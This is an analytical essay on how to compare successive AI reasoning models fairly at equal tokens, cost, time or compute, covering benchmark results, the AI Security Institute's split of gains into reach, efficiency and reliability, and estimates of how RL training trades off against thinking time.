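The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-5.5*, accepts that cost and speed matter but argues that absolute ability does too. Some tasks require a minimum level of ability, and a model below it fails however cheaply it runs. For example, a 40% saving in tokens doesn't help a user who needs a proof that neither model can find. This objection concerns the most demanding of the three meanings of "smarter", the accuracy at which the curve levels off.

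### From equal tokens to equal cost

GPT-5.5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice as much as GPT-5.4. It uses 60% as many tokens, so a run costs 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times as much, which is the 20% increase that Artificial Analysis measured.

To compare the models at equal cost, let r be the new model's price per token divided by the old one's. For the price of t tokens from model A, a user gets t/r tokens from model B:

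gap at equal cost = S(B, t/r) − S(A, t)

If B gains d points for every tenfold increase in tokens, this becomes

gap at equal cost = gap at equal tokens − d × log10(r)

Doubling the price therefore reduces B's lead by about 0.3 × d points. A 10-point lead at equal tokens becomes a 4-point lead if d is 20, and a 2-point deficit if d is 40. B is the better buy only if A would need more than r times as many tokens to match it.

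The Artificial Analysis figures allow a rough estimate of d. At medium effort GPT-5.5 scored the same as Claude Opus 4.7, which was 57, for about $1,200. At its highest setting it scored 60 and cost 30% less than Claude's $4,800, or about $3,400. Three points for 2.8 times the money makes d about 6.7. GPT-5.4 must have cost about $2,800. On these figures, GPT-5.5 leads by about 4.5 points at GPT-5.4's token count and by about 2.5 points at GPT-5.4's cost. (The first number is an extrapolation, because GPT-5.5 has no setting that uses so many tokens.)

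The benefit looks larger when we compare the models' costs at the same score. GPT-5.5 at medium effort reached GPT-5.4's top score at less than half the cost. This comparison overstates the saving if GPT-5.4 could also have scored nearly 57 at a lower effort setting.

*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) provides a second test because its results now include both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at several effort levels. The benchmark has 200 problems in mathematics, coding and science and counts every output token. The table compares GPT-5.4's score at medium effort with GPT-5.5's estimated scores at the same number of tokens and at half as many. These estimates are interpolated between GPT-5.5's effort levels on a logarithmic scale.

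| | GPT-5.4, medium effort | GPT-5.5, same tokens | GPT-5.5, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (40 questions) | 75% | about 85% | about 77% |
| Coding (60 problems) | 93% | about 99% | about 96% |

In science, a 10-point lead at equal tokens shrinks to about 2 points at equal cost, which is less than one question.

On the whole benchmark, GPT-5.4 is ahead at about equal cost. It scored 82% at medium effort for $9.50, while GPT-5.5 scored 75% at low effort for $9.60. I would not put much weight on this comparison, because it depends on mathematics results that look faulty. GPT-5.4's average output on mathematics falls from 4,646 tokens at low effort to 3,235 at medium and 659 at high, and raising the effort should not shorten the output that much.

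The score lost to a doubled price also depends on the benchmark. ARC Prize, as quoted by thezvi, lists GPT-5.5's score and cost at each effort level on its visual puzzles. Halving the spending from the maximum would lower the score by roughly 12 points from 85% on ARC-AGI-2, but by only about 4 points from 95% on the easier ARC-AGI-1.

### What else changed besides the reasoning training

GPT-5.5 also has a new base model. According to *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026), it is the first public release built on this model, which is codenamed Spud and is OpenAI's first scale-up in pre-training since GPT-4.5. Better pre-training can raise a score at equal tokens without any improvement in the RL, so the gap between the two curves reflects the combined effect of pre-training and RL. Separating the two effects would require a model that combines the new base model with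 the old RL recipe, or the old base model with the new RL recipe, and OpenAI has released neither.

A larger base model would also do more computation per token. The doubled price is some evidence that GPT-5.5 is larger, but the price includes a profit margin as well as costs. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 produces tokens as quickly as GPT-5.4 in real use, but it also redesigned the serving software and ran the model on newer Nvidia systems, so we can't infer the model's size from its speed either. Only OpenAI knows how much computation GPT-5.5 needs per token. The gap at equal computation is the 4.5 points estimated at equal tokens if GPT-5.5 needs the same computation per token as GPT-5.4, and about 2.5 points if it needs twice as much.

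### When the wordier model scores lower

Across different models, a higher token count often goes with a lower score. In the OckBench results, the small Qwen3.5-9B answered 21.5% of questions correctly, averaging 116,200 tokens per answer. The largest model in the family, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, answered 67.5% correctly with an average of 26,200. On mathematics, the small model averaged about 200,000 tokens and solved 9% of the problems. Most of that text was evidently not useful, and cutting the large model's budget or raising the small one's would not make their thinking comparable.

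Du and colleagues call the expense of such long answers an "overthinking tax". Their benchmark probably makes it look larger than it usually is, because they selected problems on which models differed most in length. They also combine accuracy and tokens into a single score:

OckScore = accuracy − 10 × ln(T / 10,000 + 1)

T is the average number of output tokens. For long answers, doubling the length lowers the score by nearly 7 points. By this measure GPT-5.5 scores 82.2 at medium effort and 81.6 at the highest setting, although its accuracy rises from 86% to 90%. As Du and colleagues say, the penalty of 10 is a choice. A user who badly needs the extra right answers would choose a smaller one. The accuracy and token count at each setting are more informative than the combined score.

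Ou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOrgBench*, found that the link between tokens and scores can change from one kind of task to another, even for the same models. They had AI agents sort scattered records into folders. "Recap" tasks used meeting notes, "Thread" tasks used discussions of software issues, and "Design" tasks used extracts from design proposals. An output scored 100 if it agreed fully with the way the source had organised the records. These are some of the averages, with thousands of tokens per task in brackets:

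| | Recap | Thread | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.0 (147) | 50.2 (402) | 78.6 (95) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 40.0 (85) | 65.6 (247) | 91.9 (84) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49.4 (72) | 73.2 (185) | 92.7 (86) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76.5 (305) | 76.4 (979) | 95.1 (342) |

GPT-6.1 Sol used four to five times as many tokens as Claude Sonnet 5.5 on all three kinds of task. It scored 27 points higher on Recap but only about 3 higher on Thread. Token use alone can't explain the Recap lead, because Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash used even more tokens on Recap (363,000) and scored 38.8.

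The two Haiku models are easier to compare. Haiku 5.5 scored higher than Haiku 4.5 on every kind of task with 12% to 42% fewer tokens, so its lead at equal tokens should be at least as large as the lead in the table. (Haiku 4.5 ran at its provider's default effort and Haiku 5.5 at medium.) GPT-6 Luna is harder to assess because it beat GPT-5.6 Luna by 1.0 to 4.1 points while using 6% to 27% more tokens, and without its curve we can't tell how much the extra tokens helped.

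The extra tokens may not have helped at all. Ou and colleagues ran another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, at both medium and high effort. At high effort it used 12% more tokens and scored 1.0 point lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0 points lower to 0.7 higher. Matching token budgets hardly matters when the curve of score against tokens is this flat, but on a steep curve, a small mismatch could hide an entire generation's progress or make it appear where there was none.

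In an analysis of longer-term trends written during a fellowship at MIRI, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla averaged the scores of the ten best models at each token budget for each half-year of releases. Newer groups scored higher with the same number of tokens. They also kept improving up to larger budgets, but the gain from each extra token showed no consistent trend. Each period's average covers different models, and the newer ones were often trained with more compute, so we can't tell from the averages how much of the improvement came from RL.

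### Tokens, dollars, seconds and operations

The comparison between the two Qwen models depends heavily on what is plotted on the horizontal axis. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses. The small model uses all 9 billion of its parameters for each token, while the large one uses only 17 billion of its 397 billion.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
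|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 21.5% | 67.5% |
| Output tokens per answer | 116,200 | 26,200 |
| Operations per answer (estimate) | 2.1 × 10^15 | 0.9 × 10^15 |
| Cost of the 200-problem run | $3.50 | $12.30 |

The small model used 4.4 times as many tokens and about 2.4 times as many operations, but cost less than a third as much. It was still slightly cheaper per correct answer, at 8 cents against 9. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched GPT-5.4's accuracy using 26 times as many tokens, at half the cost.

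Tokens are easy to count and aren't affected by a provider's pricing, which makes them the best of the four for following one model across effort settings. They are worse for comparing models, which differ in size and in their tokenizers, the components that divide text into tokens. Kan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.7 has a new tokenizer that can use up to 35% more tokens for the same text. An equal token budget might therefore hold only about three quarters as much text for Opus 4.7 as for Opus 4.6. Du and colleagues ran several tokenizers over one model's answers and found that the token counts differed by at most 10%, which is too little to explain a 26-fold gap but could matter when two models are close.

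Kan and colleagues consider cost per task the right measure because customers care about what they spend. But cost per task also depends on the price the company sets, so a discount makes a model look more efficient even when its reasoning has not changed.

Time matters to someone waiting for an answer. OpenAI reports that in simulated computer-use tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. But speed also depends on hardware, demand and software. GPT-5.5, for example, has a "Fast mode" that writes 1.5 times as fast for 2.5 times the price. Running several attempts in parallel also shortens the wait, but Brown notes in *RL for LLMs* (2026) that this uses computation less efficiently than one long chain of thought.

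Floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a neural network, are the closest measure of "test-time compute". They would let researchers compare the computation used for thinking and for training in the same unit. Outsiders can estimate them for open models, but not for closed ones whose size is secret. The usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token is also inaccurate for long texts, where much of the computation goes into relating each new token to the earlier text. According to DeepSeek's figures, quoted by Kan and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs only 27% as many operations per token as DeepSeek-V3.2 when the text is a million tokens long.

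None of these measures helps if the harness changes too. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test for $26,000 with the standard harness, and 99.9% for $19,000 with OpenAI's own. The gain required no new training. OpenAI's harness kept the model's earlier reasoning between requests, so the model could reuse it.

### The models of autumn 2026

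Most comparisons published with the autumn's new models give a single point for each model rather than a curve across budgets. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat September's GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, and by 9 points on a scientific benchmark, each at less than a third of the cost. On an internal test of office work, it scored 6.2 points higher with 22% fewer output tokens.

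Two points like these are enough to set a lower bound on the gap at equal budgets. Giving the new model the old one's larger budget should not lower its score, and cutting the old model's budget to match the new one's should not raise it, so the gap on Agents' Last Exam should be at least 5.2 points at either budget. Measuring the actual gap would require running GPT-6 Astra at lower settings, or GPT-6.2 Astra at higher ones, until their budgets matched.

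Outside testers found smaller savings on other benchmarks. According to the Albanian news report *Testet e pavarura*, Artificial Analysis measured a 36% fall in cost per task, from $6.24 to $4.00, and Vals AI measured a fall of about 50%. OpenAI had cut the price of input and output tokens by 20%. If that were the only price change, the Artificial Analysis figure would imply about 20% fewer tokens, since 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8. The actual reduction is probably smaller, because OpenAI also cut the price of cached input, text the model has already processed, by 60%.

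GPT-6.2 Sol illustrates the same problem. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that it scores 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as GPT-6 Astra, but costs $1.01 a task instead of $6.24. Sol's input and output tokens cost a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra's did, so nearly all of this sixfold saving comes from the lower token price. The price may be lower because Sol is a smaller model that reasons as well per token, which would be an advance in training, or because OpenAI is accepting a thinner margin.

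Comparisons between companies are even less controlled. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at about 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra ran at its "xhigh" setting and Fable at its maximum. Astra's score also covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard left out nine that involved a fallback model. Fable's average over all 122 tasks could vary by about 7 points depending on how it would have done on those nine, and that range is wider than the reported lead.

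## Splitting a new model's gain task by task

A comparison at equal budgets shows how much a new model's average score has risen, but not what changed on individual tasks. The model may solve tasks that the old one never solved, solve the same tasks with fewer tokens, or solve them in more of its attempts. Any of these can raise the average by the same amount, and only changing the budget can distinguish them.

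### Three causes of the same gain

Suppose a benchmark has three tasks. The old model solves the first in 40% of its runs, using 0.5 million tokens. It solves the second in 60% of its runs but needs 3 million tokens, and it never solves the third. Three possible successors each improve on only one task. The last three columns give the average score with a limit of 1 million tokens, with a limit of 10 million, and when a user makes five runs of up to 10 million tokens each and counts a task as solved if any run succeeds. All the numbers are invented.

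| | What changes | 1 million | 10 million | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | – | 13% | 33% | 64% |
| More reliable successor | Solves the first task every time | 33% | 53% | 66% |
| More efficient successor | Solves the second task with 0.8 million tokens | 33% | 33% | 64% |
| Successor with wider reach | Solves the third task in 60% of runs, with 0.8 million tokens | 33% | 53% | 97% |

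At 1 million tokens, every successor leads the old model by 20 points. At 10 million, the old model has enough tokens to finish the second task, so the efficient successor's lead disappears. With five runs, the old model nearly always solves the first task at least once, so the reliable successor's lead shrinks to about 3 points. Only the successor with wider reach is still well ahead.

The cause also determines the interaction between better training and longer thinking. When the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens, the interaction is −20 points for the efficient successor, because using fewer tokens and having more of them both solve the problem of running out. The interaction is zero for the other two successors.

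### The AI Security Institute's experiment

McFadyen and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), designed their study to tell such cases apart. They tested three generations of models from each of two companies: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. Every model attempted every task in five benchmarks ten times, for a total of about 24,000 runs. In five of the ten attempts at each task, the software reported whether each submitted answer was right. In the other five, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

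All six models had the same set-up. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. When the text of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part and carried on from the summary. A separate language model ended the run if the last three or more submissions amounted to the same answer. Each run gets credit for its best submission.

The table compares the highest budget evaluators typically use with the highest in this study, and gives the average gain from moving between them.

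| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

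McFadyen and colleagues also used existing results from two cybersecurity tests. In one, ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden string, with a limit of 50 million tokens. In the other, The Last Ones, five models attempted a single simulated attack on a company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens.

The two large gains are less certain than they look. On FrontierMath, 11.7 points is between one and two of the 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether its answers were right and 8.3 points when it did not. Someone with an open question of their own usually can't give that feedback, so the smaller gain is more relevant to them.

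The small gains also have different causes. SWE-Bench Pro gained almost nothing because the comparison starts at 16 million tokens, after most of the benefit has already appeared. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench scores stayed flat as the budget grew more than 600-fold, but the models rarely used the extra tokens. Without feedback, every HealthBench run ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, as did 66% of runs on TerminalBench and at least 92% on every other benchmark. Much of the flatness therefore comes from models that had stopped producing new answers, so it is weak evidence about what millions more tokens of useful work would achieve.

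### Reach, efficiency and reliability

For each model and task, McFadyen and colleagues recorded three things:

- reach: whether the model solved the task in at least two separate runs
- efficiency: the median number of output tokens in the successful runs, for tasks within the model's reach
- reliability: the share of runs that succeeded, again for tasks within its reach

They then fitted a regression for each of these on each benchmark, leaving out The Last Ones because it is only one task. The regression estimates how the outcome changes with a model's release date, holding the task's difficulty constant, and includes a term for whether newer models improve more on hard tasks than on easy ones. Difficulty is measured by how often the models in the study solve the task. Release dates run from 0 for the oldest model to 1 for the newest, so each coefficient is the fitted change from oldest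 to newest on a task of average difficulty. For efficiency, the outcome is the base-10 logarithm of the token count, so a coefficient of −0.599 means the newest model needs 10^−0.599, or about a quarter, of the oldest model's tokens.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
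| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | −32% (not significant) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | +7% (not significant) |
| HealthBench | +10 | +1 (not significant) | −49% |

Reach rose on all six benchmarks, reliability on five, and efficiency on four. Reach improved significantly more on harder tasks in capture-the-flag, TerminalBench and FrontierMath. The same was true of reliability in capture-the-flag and FrontierMath.

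The pattern differs between benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, newer models solved more questions, and solved them more often, but no more quickly. On HealthBench, they were closer to the efficient successor in the example, using half the tokens per solution with little other change. (HealthBench scores are continuous, so "solved" there means scoring above 0.38, the median.) The FrontierMath figures are the largest but the least reliable, because they depend on 12 public problems, some of which may have been in the newer models' training data.

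These are net changes. AISI notes in a footnote that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. An average gain of 10 points can therefore combine larger gains on some tasks with losses on others.

### How cleanly the three components separate

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the gains between generations come mainly from reach and reliability. I think the token limits make this conclusion partly unavoidable. When the limit is far above what most tasks need, using fewer tokens can't raise a model's score. The efficient successor, for example, gained nothing at 10 million tokens. At a limit of 1 million, the same saving would have brought the second task within its reach, and the regression would have classified that as a gain in reach. The 75% saving on cybersecurity tasks could account for much of the gain at a tight limit.

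Reach has the opposite problem, because it includes skill at using a large budget. A model that first solves a task after 8 million tokens may reason better at every step, or it may have become better at summarising its own work, abandoning a failed approach and trying something new. Reach counts both, but better reasoning at every step raises the score at any budget, while better management of long work is an interaction between training and thinking time that appears only at long budgets.

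Two further measurements help to separate these. The onset is the number of tokens at which a model's average first exceeds 5%, and the slope is how much the average then rises for each tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared both with release dates using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two orders match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Newer models tended to start succeeding with fewer tokens on every benchmark (τ from −0.33 to −0.47), so their gains are not limited to high token counts. But the tendency is loose. Six models make 15 pairs, and a τ of −0.33 means that 10 pairs fit the pattern and 5 go against it.

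The slope rose clearly with release date on capture-the-flag (0.94), FrontierMath (0.60) and TerminalBench (0.60). The values for the other three benchmarks were between −0.07 and 0.20. AISI makes the general claim that newer models gain more from additional compute, but the evidence supports this well for only about half of these benchmarks.

Dividing a fixed token budget among several runs provides more evidence. On FrontierMath, ten runs of 1 million tokens together solved slightly more problems than one run of 10 million, 65% against 63% averaged over the six models. But for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, the single long run did better, even though ten runs offer ten chances to be lucky. On all five main benchmarks, the advantage of splitting the budget tended to be smaller for newer models. We would expect this if they had become more reliable, since a model that usually succeeds has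 little to gain from a fresh start. The FrontierMath result also suggests that the newest models have learned to make progress deep into a long run.

The two-run rule makes reach depend partly on reliability. A model that solves a task in 10% of its runs has only an 8% chance of succeeding at least twice in five runs. At a 30% success rate, that chance is 47%. Many tasks that seem newly within reach could therefore be ones the old model solved rarely. The regression can't distinguish these from tasks on which the old model's success rate was zero, and the difference matters a great deal to a user with a checker and a budget for retries.

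Efficiency covers only the tasks a model can solve, and newer models can solve harder ones, which may need more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on tasks that every model could solve. The token savings on these tasks were 60% on capture-the-flag, 39% on TerminalBench, 22% on SWE-Bench Pro and 37% on HealthBench, so the finding holds on all four benchmarks. FrontierMath had only four such tasks, too few to analyse. However, the tasks that every model can solve are mostly the easier ones. Only 27 of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks qualified, and the check can't show whether newer models save tokens on the other 44.

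The check also doesn't cover the tokens used in failed runs. Suppose a model succeeds twice in five runs, using 1 million tokens in each success and 5 million in each failure. It has used 17 million tokens for two solutions, or 8.5 million per solution, but its efficiency is recorded as 1 million. If a newer model fails less often, some of the tokens it saves will be counted as a gain in reliability instead of efficiency.

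### Why smooth averages hide abrupt changes

In AISI's earlier cybersecurity tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (ICML 2026), Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain this kind of steady gain without assuming that each doubling makes the model a little better at every task. They examined individual tasks in two tests of AI agents and found that the number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies little, on a logarithmic scale, between successful runs. The chance of success on that task therefore stays low until the budget approaches the necessary amount, then rises quickly.

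They approximate each task's curve with a sigmoid. A simple version, for a model's chance of solving task j within t tokens, is

P_j(t) = r_j / (1 + (κ_j / t)^s)

Here r_j is the chance of success with an ample budget, κ_j is the number of tokens at which the model has half that chance, and s is how abruptly the curve rises. The benchmark score S(m, t) is the average of these curves. Reach means that r_j goes from zero to a positive value, reliability means that r_j increases, and efficiency means that κ_j falls.

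The number of solved tasks, plotted against the logarithm of the token budget, forms a straight line when the thresholds κ_j are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If 100 tasks have thresholds spread evenly in this way between 10,000 and 100 million tokens, every tenfold increase in the budget adds about 25 solved tasks and every doubling adds 7 or 8. Real thresholds vary widely, partly because tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's cybersecurity suite were solved only at budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

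The slope of a performance curve therefore depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark contains. A model can appear to gain nothing between 1 million and 10 million tokens because few of the benchmark's tasks need that many tokens. This also affects estimates of the gain from training at equal tokens. These estimates often extend a line beyond its measured points, which assumes that the tasks outside the measured range are spread out like those inside it.

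With independent retries, a model that solves a task once in a hundred short attempts has a 10% chance of at least one success after 11 attempts, but needs 230 for a 90% chance. That range is much wider than the one Jorgensen and colleagues found within single long runs. They explain the narrow range with a random walk, a process that moves forward by many small, partly random steps. Lucky and unlucky steps largely cancel out over a long walk, so its total length is fairly predictable.

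Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied repeated attempts and confirmed that the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average failure rate over a set of problems falls much more slowly, following a power law, because the hardest problems remain unsolved long after the easy ones are solved. The average curve for retries, like the one for long runs, therefore has a different shape from the curve for any individual task.

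The task-by-task view could also reduce the number of tokens needed to compare models. A full evaluation like the one Jorgensen and colleagues describe uses five runs on each of 107 tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens a run, or up to 27 billion tokens for one model. They could tell successive generations apart by fitting their model to 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens. But they could not predict well which previously unsolved tasks a new model would solve, so evaluators still need long runs to find that out.

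### Solving harder problems without using fewer tokens

Benchmark tasks differ in so many ways that their difficulty is hard to control. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, used problems whose size they could set exactly. They tested five versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek made by training smaller models to imitate R1. The tasks were adding a list of n numbers, checking whether n brackets nest properly, telling whether a string of n digits contains an even number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list of n. The size n ranged from 2 to 500, with 100 problems at each value.

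For each model, they fitted the chance of a right answer as

p(n) = p_∞ + (p_0 − p_∞) × exp(−n / ν)

The chance starts near p_0 for tiny problems and falls towards p_∞ for very long ones. The scale ν is roughly how large a problem the model can handle. On addition, ν rose from 26 numbers for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. Laber and colleagues estimate that ν grows with the 0.69th power of the parameter count (95% interval 0.53 to 0.85), so doubling the parameters lets a model handle sums about 1.6 times as long.

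Larger models did not use noticeably fewer tokens. Among correct answers, length grew with problem size at a similar rate in every model, and overall length showed no clear trend with model size. On the position task, the estimated exponent for the effect of model size on length was −0.03. In the terms used above, the larger models had wider reach but no better efficiency.

The evidence that reach grows with model size is stronger than the evidence that token use stays flat. The exponent for token use is −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.32 to 0.25. Over a 47-fold range of sizes, that allows the largest model to use anything from 0.3 to 2.6 times as many tokens as the smallest, so a substantial saving is still possible. The five models were also built on different base models with different tokenizers, as Laber and colleagues acknowledge, and the fitted lengths rise and fall from one size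 to the next. Their length measure, like McFadyen and colleagues' efficiency measure, counts only right answers. The growth in reach is itself less certain on two tasks, brackets and even or odd counts, where the better-fitting version of their statistical model gives exponents between 0.07 and 0.34 and several of the intervals include zero.

This experiment varies model size rather than RL training. All five models learned from the same teacher, which may be why their answers are of similar length. The experiment still shows that a gain at equal tokens need not be a gain at equal computation. The largest model could add lists about 14 times as long as the smallest could, but each of its tokens took roughly 47 times as much computation.

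## How much training compute equals how much thinking time

A laboratory with more computing power can put it into further RL training or let its models think for longer. To choose between them, it needs to know how much training gives the same improvement as a given increase in thinking, which a breakdown of past gains doesn't show. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) estimates that a developer needs ten times as much RL training to get the improvement that comes from about three times as much thinking.

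### The slopes of the o1 and o3 charts

Ord measured the slopes of the two charts in the o1 announcement, one plotting AIME accuracy against RL compute and the other against the amount of thinking. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord later found a version with relative figures, which confirms that each axis covers a factor of about 100. He also used a chart from the launch of o3, the successor to o1, which shows accuracy on another version of the AIME as RL compute increases a thousandfold for o1 and a further tenfold for o3.

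| Chart | Increase in compute | AIME score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, thinking | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1, RL training | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, RL training | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

The thinking line is about twice as steep as the training lines. If R is the RL compute and t the number of tokens per answer, the charts suggest a score of roughly

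S = a + b_R × log10(R) + b_T × log10(t)

where b_R is half of b_T. Multiplying R by x then has the same effect as multiplying t by

y = x^(b_R / b_T) = √x

Ten times as much RL has the same effect as about three times as much thinking, because the square root of 10 is 3.2. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much thinking, so it would take 10,000 times as much RL (100 squared).

These numbers are rounded. The ratio of the slopes in the table is 0.55 or 0.52, not exactly one half, so the same climb would take about 4,300 or 7,400 times as much RL. The rounding hardly matters for a single tenfold increase.

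The thinking slope is supported by more evidence than the training slope. Ord found a similar thinking slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Mock AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, although some other models level off below 80% or climb more slowly. The training slope comes from the AIME alone, because Ord knew of no OpenAI RL training curves for any other benchmark.

The training charts may also make RL look better than it is. The formula treats t as fixed during training, but answers tend to lengthen as RL proceeds. If t grows in proportion to R^k, the slope of the training chart is b_R + k × b_T. If answers become 1.8 times as long with each tenfold increase in RL, k is about 0.25. Half of the training slope then comes from longer thinking, and ten times as much RL is worth only 1.8 times as much thinking. If answers become 3.2 times as long, b_R is zero and all of the training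 slope comes from longer thinking.

### Checks at equal tokens

Ord's other evidence avoids this problem because it compares how many tokens models need to reach the same score. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1. On OpenAI's charts, o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, as the rule predicts. On SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5.

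The first comparison is the better test because outsiders don't know how much RL GPT-5 had. Ord can only say that the result would fit another tenfold increase. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI prioritised post-training for GPT-5, which makes a large increase plausible but doesn't show how large it was.

Successive models also differ in more than their RL training. If o3 had a better base model than o1, that accounts for some of the threefold reduction in tokens, and RL contributed less than Ord's rule implies. This objection weakens the evidence for the exact rate, but it doesn't support the view that RL scales well.

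A more damaging objection is that all the training slopes come from one company. Ord replies that other leading laboratories have models roughly as good as OpenAI's, which suggests that none of them gets notably more from RL. This inference is weak because a competitor could have reached the same scores with a steeper slope and less RL, or with better pre-training. Epoch AI calls the data on RL scaling thin, which is fair.

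### Where the exchange rate breaks down

Taken literally, the rule implies that if xAI's Grok 4 had 10,000 times as much RL as an early checkpoint of the same model, the checkpoint could match the finished model by thinking 100 times as long. This is implausible. GPT-4o failed to catch o1-preview even with a million tokens, which is good evidence that a model with little or no reasoning training can't catch up by thinking longer.

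Ord already gives part of the answer, since he credits RL with letting models make productive use of chains of thought about 30 times as long. The exchange rate can only apply to models that have already learned to use long thinking. (With no RL, log10(R) is undefined.) But if RL keeps making long thinking more productive, b_T rises with R, and an exchange rate measured on o1 won't hold for its successors.

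*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) works out what this does to the best use of a budget in a simple mathematical model. A developer divides a fixed amount of compute C between N training examples and k attempts at answering:

C = N × c_N + k × c_k

Here c_N and c_k are the compute needed for one example and one attempt. In this model, training can also increase the rate at which additional attempts reduce errors. While that rate is still increasing, the best policy puts more compute into training than a calculation with a fixed rate would recommend. Once the rate stops changing, the fixed-rate calculation is accurate. The model is far simpler than a language model, so it doesn't establish which case applies to today's systems, but it shows that a fixed exchange rate can undervalue training.

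### Training curves that bend

Since no straight line can hold all the way to 100%, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead:

S(C) = S_0 + (A − S_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

S_0 is the starting score, C is now the RL compute alone, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. In their largest experiment, they fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of RL on a model with 8 billion parameters. The fitted curve closely predicted the scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours on unseen problems of the same kind as the training problems.

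Once the curve bends, each further tenfold increase in RL compute is worth less extra thinking. For an invented example, suppose S_0 is 20%, A is 60%, B is 1, and each tenfold increase in thinking adds 30 points. Starting from C_mid, the first tenfold increase in RL compute raises the score from 40% to about 56%, the same gain as thinking 3.5 times as long. The next tenfold increase adds only 3 points, the same gain as thinking 1.3 times as long. Ord's rule could therefore be accurate for the range OpenAI plotted but greatly overstate the value of RL beyond it.

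A developer can also raise the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues raised it by changing the loss function, and in one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling, A, from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens in training instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the final score. A much larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. How much additional RL helps therefore depends on the recipe, the model and the thinking time allowed in training.

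*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the level a model reaches after RL can be forecast from how well it predicts text after pre-training, and that its speed of improvement during RL can be forecast from the amount of pre-training data. If that holds for the largest models, b_R depends partly on the base model. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) also does not treat the published RL equations as a universal law, and uses them mainly to distinguish changes that raise the ceiling from changes that help a model approach it faster.

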